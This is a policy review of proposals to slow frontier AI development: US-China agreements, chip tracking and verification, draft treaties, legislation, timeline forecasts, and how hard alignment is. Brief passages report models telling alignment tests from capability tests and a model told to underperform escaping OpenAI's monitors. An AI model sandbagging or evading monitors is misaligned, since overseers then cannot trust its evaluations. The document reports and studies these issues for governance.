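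*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, sets out the steps a slowdown would require. The companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means, which could be a limit on what models can do, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes into new systems. They would then need a way to check that everyone complies, such as independent evaluators who work inside each company. After that, the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, turn the companies' consensus into law so that none of them could back out, and eventually extend it to other countries.

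Governments will not agree to a slowdown without evidence that persuades them. In September, President Trump indicated he was not interested in one, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. Singer thought Beijing's position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, the American lead delays an agreement. If Chinese models are eight months behind, Beijing would see such signs eight months after the United States does, unless American developers find a way to share their evidence convincingly.

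Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about AI name certain events in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, and agree to take a slowdown more seriously if enough of them happen. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have rushed past earlier red lines with almost no hesitation. A sign as clear as mass unemployment could also come too late for any measure that takes two years to prepare.

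Even a government convinced that safety measures are needed must have legal authority and people who can use it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years. The same shortage affects diplomacy. Trump and Xi Jinping made talks on AI safety a main result of their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that neither government has an institution that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. Without one, the leaders' approval opens a channel for talks, but nobody can set thresholds or follow up. In the United States, the officials in charge also change with each administration.

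### Finding the chips

Two governments that distrust each other gain little from an agreement unless each can detect cheating. Training a model leaves few traces visible to outsiders, but it requires large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make. Most proposals for verifying compliance therefore start with locating the chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), most of the chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC. Inspectors at the factories would track new chips from production onward.

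Current knowledge is much poorer than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The wide range suggests that sellers' records often don't show where a chip goes after its first sale. It does not refute the 98.5% estimate, since many smuggled chips may have ended up in large, visible data centres, and investigators working under an agreement would have access that Epoch lacked.

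Governments could start improving those records now, without an agreement. American guidance on export controls does little to help, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). The Commerce Department let firms that had bought controlled equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. It also did not require chip makers to check whether their orders end up with Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. Every untracked sale adds to the number of chips that someone would have to find later.

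### Checking what the chips do

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. Many agreements would let data centres keep serving customers but require them to limit training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of a government wanting the other side to prove that certain chips only run finished models and do not train new ones. Possible tools include security features inside the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could provide a further check.

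David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to use. If governments agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

Whether tools for checking compliance must come first depends on the agreement. A complete shutdown is comparatively easy to check, because a data centre without power cannot train anything, but it would cut off everybody who uses AI. A slowdown that keeps AI services running is far less disruptive, but checking it requires tools that do not exist yet. By making a less disruptive agreement possible, these tools could also make governments more willing to sign one.

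Alexander estimates that the technology will take one to two years to get ready, which is probably optimistic. Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper published a month before GPT-3's release, so researchers have been working on the problem for more than six years, though with little money. Leicht and Singer describe the science as immature and think it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

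The cost, at least, seems manageable. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. He put the later cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre.

Verification research can start before there is political agreement. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that early research and policy can make an agreement more likely by reducing its cost and easing security concerns about inspections. He expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for some uses, such as AI in weapons. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated verification project even for a government building AGI itself.

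| Step | What it depends on | Published time or date |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading governments | Evidence that each of them believes | A decision in 2028 or 2029 in *AI 2040* |
| Legal authority and expert staff | Political will and money | Years, according to Winter and Bullock |
| Locating the chips | Sellers' records and inspections | Feasible for 98.5% of chips, in the AI Futures Project's estimate |
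| Tools for checking chip use | Research, which can start at once | One to two years, according to Alexander |
| Agreement | Political will, located chips and, unless data centres close, checking tools | 2029 in *AI 2040* |
| Enforcement | Inspectors and continued cooperation | As long as the agreement lasts |

For an agreement at the start of 2029, serious work on the tools would have to begin by January 2028 if it takes one year, or by January 2027 if it takes two.

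### The deal in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, AI Futures Project researchers expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. In their scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's chips. Companies publish their AI research, so Chinese and other developers catch up with the leaders.

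In the scenario, both countries then raise the permitted level of AI capability together in the early 2030s. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. By around 2040, researchers have solved alignment well enough to continue.

Alexander thinks China might sign because its leaders share many of American leaders' worries, and because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Mowshowitz quotes several critics who disagree. One thinks China would accept equality but never a deal that preserves American superiority, and another adds that America will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal would satisfy both governments. Plan A does let Chinese companies catch up, so America may be harder to persuade than China. Mowshowitz replies that other agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them attractive.

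Any agreement would also have to last until the research is finished. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before breaking down, whereas the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips also limits the time available. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress. Better chips and methods would meanwhile make dangerous training possible with less and less hardware, so the agreement postpones the capability deadline but does not remove it.

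If the agreement breaks down, the world could even end up worse off, because companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race could start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Under Plan A, governments would therefore arrange for data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses. This should discourage cheating, but it requires both sides to trust that the threat would work in a crisis.

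Ramez Naam, another critic, objects that the restrictions are authoritarian in practice, even though the AI Futures Project intends the opposite. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers part of this objection. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. Governments would therefore not need to watch personal devices. They would still gain great power over the licensed data centres, which Naam also objects to.

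Nate Soares has nearly the opposite worry, that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and he prefers a full shutdown. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a shutdown. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic but expects a full shutdown to be politically unstable, because people have little reason to keep an agreement that offers them nothing for decades.

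A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the scenario leaves out the possibility of candidates promising to nationalise AI companies. The reader argued that this is the simplest promise a candidate can make once voters fear AI and distrust the companies that make it.

The AI Futures Project itself puts the chance of Plan A or something similar happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe. He told Axios that recommending what would be best is still good, even when the audience probably won't listen.

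Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One early rule could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. American law would no longer have to wait for the treaty, which is the slowest negotiation in the plan.

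### Building the ability to halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, want a stricter agreement. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs from 10²² upwards. Governments would track any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

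The MIRI draft sets its limit at sixteen chips, which fit in a cupboard, so it requires much finer tracking than a deal that mainly covers enormous data centres. Satellites would be of little use for the smallest sites. The low limit does leave a wide safety margin, because anyone who hid a few hundred chips would still be far from the frontier.

The MIRI researchers believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it. If methods improved at the pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, then after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what previously took eight times as much computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods. Plan A instead has companies publish their methods, which makes supervision easier but also helps anyone with hidden chips.

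In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher propose that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally. Governments could then call a halt when they decided one was necessary. Barnett and Scher expect that a halt will be needed, but a government that is unsure could still support building the switch.

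A government that waits for clear evidence of danger before it starts building the switch may finish too late, and a company's if-then commitments carry the same risk. If the switch already exists, the government only has to decide to use it. The SL5 task force wants companies to prepare secure data centres early for the same reason.

Governments might use the off switch too early or for the wrong purpose. The draft treaty's MIRI backers accept some authoritarian risk, though they consider it smaller than on the present course. They also acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections, but they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous than all of this. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet. That is also an obstacle to the off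 switch, because governments will hesitate to pay for a way to stop something they want to continue.

### Preparing without deciding to pause

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), oppose a halt on its merits, and in April 2026 they thought it had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They still want governments to prepare on a very large scale. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later.

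The case for acting early rests on four assumptions. Within ten years, AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what abilities and dangers it will bring. Its military importance means it will need some government oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late or badly.

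Most of the measures concern information. Companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially report more sensitive details to a federal agency. Independent auditors would check whether the policies are adequate and whether companies follow them. Employees could report serious dangers to the government even when nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock consider the burden of these measures small. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

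They also want rules that an agency can change quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading system. If the bill had become law, changing its definition of a covered model would have required another bill, whereas a regulator could have updated the definition directly.

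Hiring may be the hardest part, since AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they consider even the British funding far too low. They would fund a programme with a 95% chance of wasting its money and a 5% chance of helping, because so much is at stake.

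One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and skilled staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They left out broader emergency powers, citing the American defence department's dispute with Anthropic as a case where the government appeared to use such powers to punish a company.

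Radical optionality shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but it does not give safety researchers more time before dangerous AI arrives. It also assumes that governments will recognise the right moment to act. Many of the preparations themselves need legislation, and Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Winter and Bullock cite that figure when they warn against blocking state laws before a federal replacement exists.

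Much of this preparation would also help with a halt or a deal with China. A government that already employs experts and receives reports from developers could negotiate sooner and notice cheating more easily. But the strategy lacks international measures, and a government cannot use national reporting rules to find out what happens in another country's data centres.

### Does slowing down give away the lead?

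The argument for a slowdown is that competition uses up the time safety research needs. Each company brings the capability deadline forward for all of them, and a company that stops to do safety work falls behind. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of such a race to have only a small lead and not to slow down on its own. *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal because both countries could take the time they need without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

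Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in liberal democracies would lower the long-term risk from AI, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue AI research. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too.

Whether the United States would keep its lead during a pause depends on how much the pause also slows China. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and stops for 14 months of safety work. If China continues at full speed, it ends up six months ahead. If China progresses at half its usual pace because it has no new American ideas to follow, it advances by seven months and is still a month behind. The two are level if China keeps about 57% of its normal pace.

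The United States' lead over China in computing power gives it some time to put laws and agreements in place. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compared Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If both were equally efficient, a training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. China has plenty of energy, but more power stations would not quickly close the gap, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips do less computing per unit of energy.

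The comparison covers only two sites, but a country can train models across several sites or rent computing power abroad. A lead in chips is also not the same as a lead in models. Fudan University summarises a May 2026 report in which Anthropic warned that Chinese developers could narrow the gap in models to a few months through loopholes in export controls, overseas data centres and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A short American pause might erase a lead that small, even though a lead in chips can survive one. Enforcing export controls better and protecting model weights would therefore make a slowdown safer.

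The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that extra time is worth much. He asks what anyone could have worked out in 2023 that would have made Mythos safe. This is a good argument against pausing long before the dangerous systems exist, but a weaker one against Plan A, which continues development until AI matches top human experts and pauses when researchers can study those systems and work with them.

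### The law in December 2026

The laws in force mainly give governments and the public more information. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also mainly a transparency law. The EU's AI Act goes further. Under its code of practice, developers document how they assess and reduce each model's risks, and regulators have been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

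Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before regulators could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, though the state had already spent most of 2024 debating an earlier bill, SB 1047.

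Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
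- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the rule covered only release, a company could still use a dangerous model internally.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

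Until such a law exists, companies that want to slow down together have to agree among themselves, which raises antitrust concerns. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported a slowdown. The suit may fail, but it makes an industry agreement on pace, the first step in Leicht and Singer's sequence, legally risky.

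Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be quicker because it needs no act of Congress, but it offers companies less protection. A law that set the pace for all companies would largely remove the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

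The SAFE AI Act would come closest to such a law, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed it on January 1, 2027, they would start in July 2028. That is about six months before the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research, so the president would have to sign the act by the end of June 2027 for the measures to start by then. If full automation came in early 2027, which Anthropic finds plausible, even a January 1 signature would put the measures in place more than a year late.

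## Where is the uncertainty widest?

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully take over AI research before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project thought this would probably happen in 2027. A SAFE AI Act signed on January 1, 2027 would take effect about six months before the takeover on the August forecast, but at least six months after it on the November forecast.

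If planners are wrong about when advanced AI will arrive, they will miscalculate the slack for every safety measure. If they misjudge how long one measure takes, they may misidentify the bottleneck. If they are wrong about whether a measure is necessary, their schedule will either include a chain of unnecessary work or omit a necessary one.

### When AI will do the research

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. All the forecasters expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

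The same group's forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Published | What the forecasters reported |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario (later revised to about 75%) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change, with even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
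| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the April figure comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better methods had made them somewhat more confident, but their forecast moved by about a year three months later.

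For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated how quickly the company's models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025, or 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

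METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, enough by itself to raise progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

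Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and AI researchers mainly improve the methods. In the example from Anthropic's policy, each normally brings a threefold gain per year, or ninefold together, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still supplies only threefold, methods must supply 27-fold, which is three years' normal progress in one.

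Better methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

pace of new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the pace of research with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

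Self-reports are weak evidence, as METR (2026) warned in July about earlier estimates of two to four times. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked public progress on seven problems in which people compete to find more efficient methods, such as training a small language model quickly. None showed a clear acceleration comparable to the one in mathematics or in finding software flaws. But companies keep their best methods secret, so public records could lag well behind.

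*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled a year later. The two companies may have had the same one-off gain at different times, in which case AI's help with research would explain little of the acceleration.

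Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pretraining loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use the measure in shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through discoveries made by AI.

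In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

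AI-assisted research could produce such a bend, but so could a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep fall should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

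Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. It was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit development. Developers held to such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

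### How wide is the range of dates?

The evidence that AI progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence for why. Already in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models. If the latest acceleration comes from AI systems doing AI research, each improvement helps produce the next, whereas a one-off gain would leave progress steady at the new rate.

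But even steady progress may leave little time. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and still got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. When they extrapolated the speed-up that staff report, they got mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These estimates span well over a year, and the true uncertainty is wider because several of the methods rely on the same data from Anthropic.

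The best evidence for slower forecasts comes from tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that cannot tell which experiments are worth running may improve its benchmark scores for years without replacing the best researchers. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who ran the tests, also found such abilities increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

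Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious than the forecasters. The company wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor and that this is not inevitable, but that it could happen before most institutions are ready for it.

### How long each safety measure takes

Lead times vary too, but by very different amounts.

| Measure | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate | Why the estimates differ |
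|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 security | Ready to switch on in 2028 | In force by mid-2030 | Chip design, construction and the time needed to switch |
| Checking what AI chips do | One to two years | Unknown, as the science is immature | Nobody has run such a system between rival states |
| Legislation | Under a year (California's SB 53) | Over five years (the EU's AI Act) | Political will and the number of parties |
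| Alignment of superintelligence | Months, with a trusted AI doing the research | More than a decade | Whether the problem resembles those already solved |

The estimates for alignment run from a few months to over ten years, a larger ratio than for any other measure with published figures. People can at least compare a new secure building, chip design or law with earlier ones, but nobody has aligned a superintelligence before.

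Leike and Kokotajlo both expect AI systems to do much of the work, so they disagree more about how often developers will have to start again than about how fast the research will go. Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps repeat training with a different design. Three stops of four months each would add a year. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year in all, and that a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research.

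### Will present methods be enough?

It is unclear how hard alignment will be, and this affects which safety measures are necessary. If today's alignment methods keep working on more capable models, developers won't need a long pause, and perhaps won't need a treaty to make one possible. If alignment is close to impossible, more research will not produce a safe superintelligence, and a lasting halt becomes the most important measure.

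Those who expect present methods to suffice can point to a fairly good record. Leike argues that heavy reinforcement learning did not have the results many researchers feared, and that agents have already corrected known faults in other models. In its roadmap, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models to be "very low (though not negligible)" with the methods it had in February 2026. An older post, *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (a "tax" is the money or performance given up for safety), argued that the usual criticisms of such methods show how they might fail, but not that failure is likely. It also warned that promising plans could become an excuse for racing ahead.

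In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) believes that the dangers of AI are serious but that people can overcome them. But Anthropic's leaders do not treat alignment as settled, and Kaplan cites uncertainty about it as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

At the other extreme, Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, doubts that anyone can fully solve alignment. People disagree about what an AI should want, and their values change, partly under the influence of AI itself. He argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation.

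As part of his case, he cites a proof that no procedure can always correctly determine whether a sufficiently general system has a given alignment property across all possible inputs. A related result is that no procedure can always tell, while a system is running, whether its next action will cause harm.

These proofs are about the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, yet programmers often prove that particular programs do. Developers only need a method that works on the AI they build, and the proofs leave open whether that is feasible.

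Großmann cites experiments on optimising a stand-in for what people want, in which more optimisation first improved the true result and then made it worse. An alignment method could therefore appear to keep improving until it fails. Tests may not reveal the turning point. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart and often noticed that a setting looked fake or that a task was a trap.

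The good behaviour of current models does little to settle the argument between optimists and pessimists, because both sides largely expected it. Suppose optimists would have given a 90% chance that the models of 2026 would look manageable, and pessimists 80%. Someone who began undecided between the two views should now favour the optimists by only 53% to 47%. Stronger evidence would have to come from models capable of hiding their faults, which are the hardest to study.

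Großmann also argues that well-aligned systems can still do great harm together, through competition or their effects on institutions. He concludes that safety work never ends. If he is right, a pause that lasts "until alignment is solved" has no end date, and planners should prepare for continuing supervision instead of a final result.

### The eight conditions of Google DeepMind's plan

Many plans assume a particular answer to these questions. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Dickens, 2026) lists eight conditions on which Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan depends. In Dickens's view, the whole plan fails if any one of them is false. He considered the plan the best he knew of from any frontier company, and wrote most of his criticism soon after the plan appeared. The ratings below weigh each condition against the evidence available in December 2026.

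| Condition | Evidence by December 2026 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps | Progress sped up, and leading forecasters underestimated by how much | Weak |
| 2. Developers have time to respond once a stronger ability appears | OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards in weeks, but deeper faults may take longer | Mixed |
| 3. Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous | Anthropic and METR disagreed about the same models | Weak |
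| 4. Tests bring out dangerous abilities where they exist | They work for many technical skills, but a model told to underperform escaped OpenAI's monitors | Mixed |
| 5. The AI that does alignment research is aligned, or its faults are easy to spot, or it need not be aligned | Agents have done useful research, though nobody can yet rule out scheming | Fairly good |
| 6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable | Google has yet to face the choice | Unknown |
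| 7. An AI able to solve alignment does not itself threaten human survival | Current models appear low-risk but cannot yet solve alignment | Mixed |
| 8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | None that bears on it directly | Unknown |

Condition 5 has the best support, mainly because any of three routes will satisfy it. Condition 3 has the most direct evidence against it. Developers could avoid this problem by adopting safeguards when they only suspect they are needed, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, for as long as they can sustain them.

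The evidence on condition 1 is less damaging to DeepMind's version of the plan, which assumes only that AI ability will not jump sharply relative to the effort put into it. An acceleration caused by ten times as much research labour would be consistent with that assumption.

Condition 8 has the least evidence, but every plan that ends in a handoff to AI researchers relies on it. Dickens gives one way it could be false. Deciding how an AI ought to behave may first require moral progress, and an AI that is not yet aligned may be unable to contribute to that. Condition 6 differs from the others because it depends on a decision rather than an undiscovered fact. Google could largely settle it by publicly committing a share of its computing power and letting outsiders check.

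### What the conditions add up to

If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 80% each, it is about 17%.

The conditions are not independent. If progress is smooth, developers will probably also have time to respond. The right figure to use for each condition is its chance given that the earlier ones are true:

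P(all eight) = P(1) × P(2 if 1 is true) × P(3 if 1 and 2 are true), and so on.

If each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of being true, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how the conditions are related. It would be 90% if all eight were always true or false together, and 66% (0.9⁴) if they formed four independent pairs whose members were always true or false together. It would be only 20% if no two conditions ever failed at the same time, because the separate 10% risks would then add up to 80%.

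Substitutes help more dependably. For condition 5, suppose developers have a 60% chance of aligning the AI researcher, a 50% chance of being able to spot its faults if it is misaligned, and a 20% chance that neither is necessary. If these are independent, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 84%. With the other seven conditions at 90% each, the plan succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 29% if aligning the researcher were the only route.

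Dickens most wants this kind of breadth across whole plans. Suppose DeepMind's plan has a 43% chance of working and an independent one, such as an international halt, has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one works is 60%. Improving DeepMind's plan alone would achieve the same only if the probability of each of its eight conditions rose from 90% to about 94%. But the two plans would have to be compatible, and a company that races ahead on the first may make a halt harder to agree on.

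Dickens's rule that one false condition means failure is probably too strict. If Google found that progress was less predictable than it had assumed, it could slow down or widen its safety margins. A false condition is most dangerous when nobody notices it, so conditions 3 and 4 are especially important.

### Which plan will circumstances allow?

The time available for safety work depends on politics and on the companies, and Greenblatt's Plans A to D are based on these differences. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5% to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it, which leaves at least an 80% chance of less favourable circumstances.

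Events in 2026 give only a rough idea about the other plans. Plan B requires the US government to help extend the American lead by years. Altman mentions, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, that AI companies have agreed to set safety standards under a White House accord on superintelligence, but standards alone do not extend anyone's lead. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. OpenAI's paused training run and Anthropic's six-week delay show some willingness to give up time, but so far only weeks of it. The present situation seems to lie between Plans C and D.

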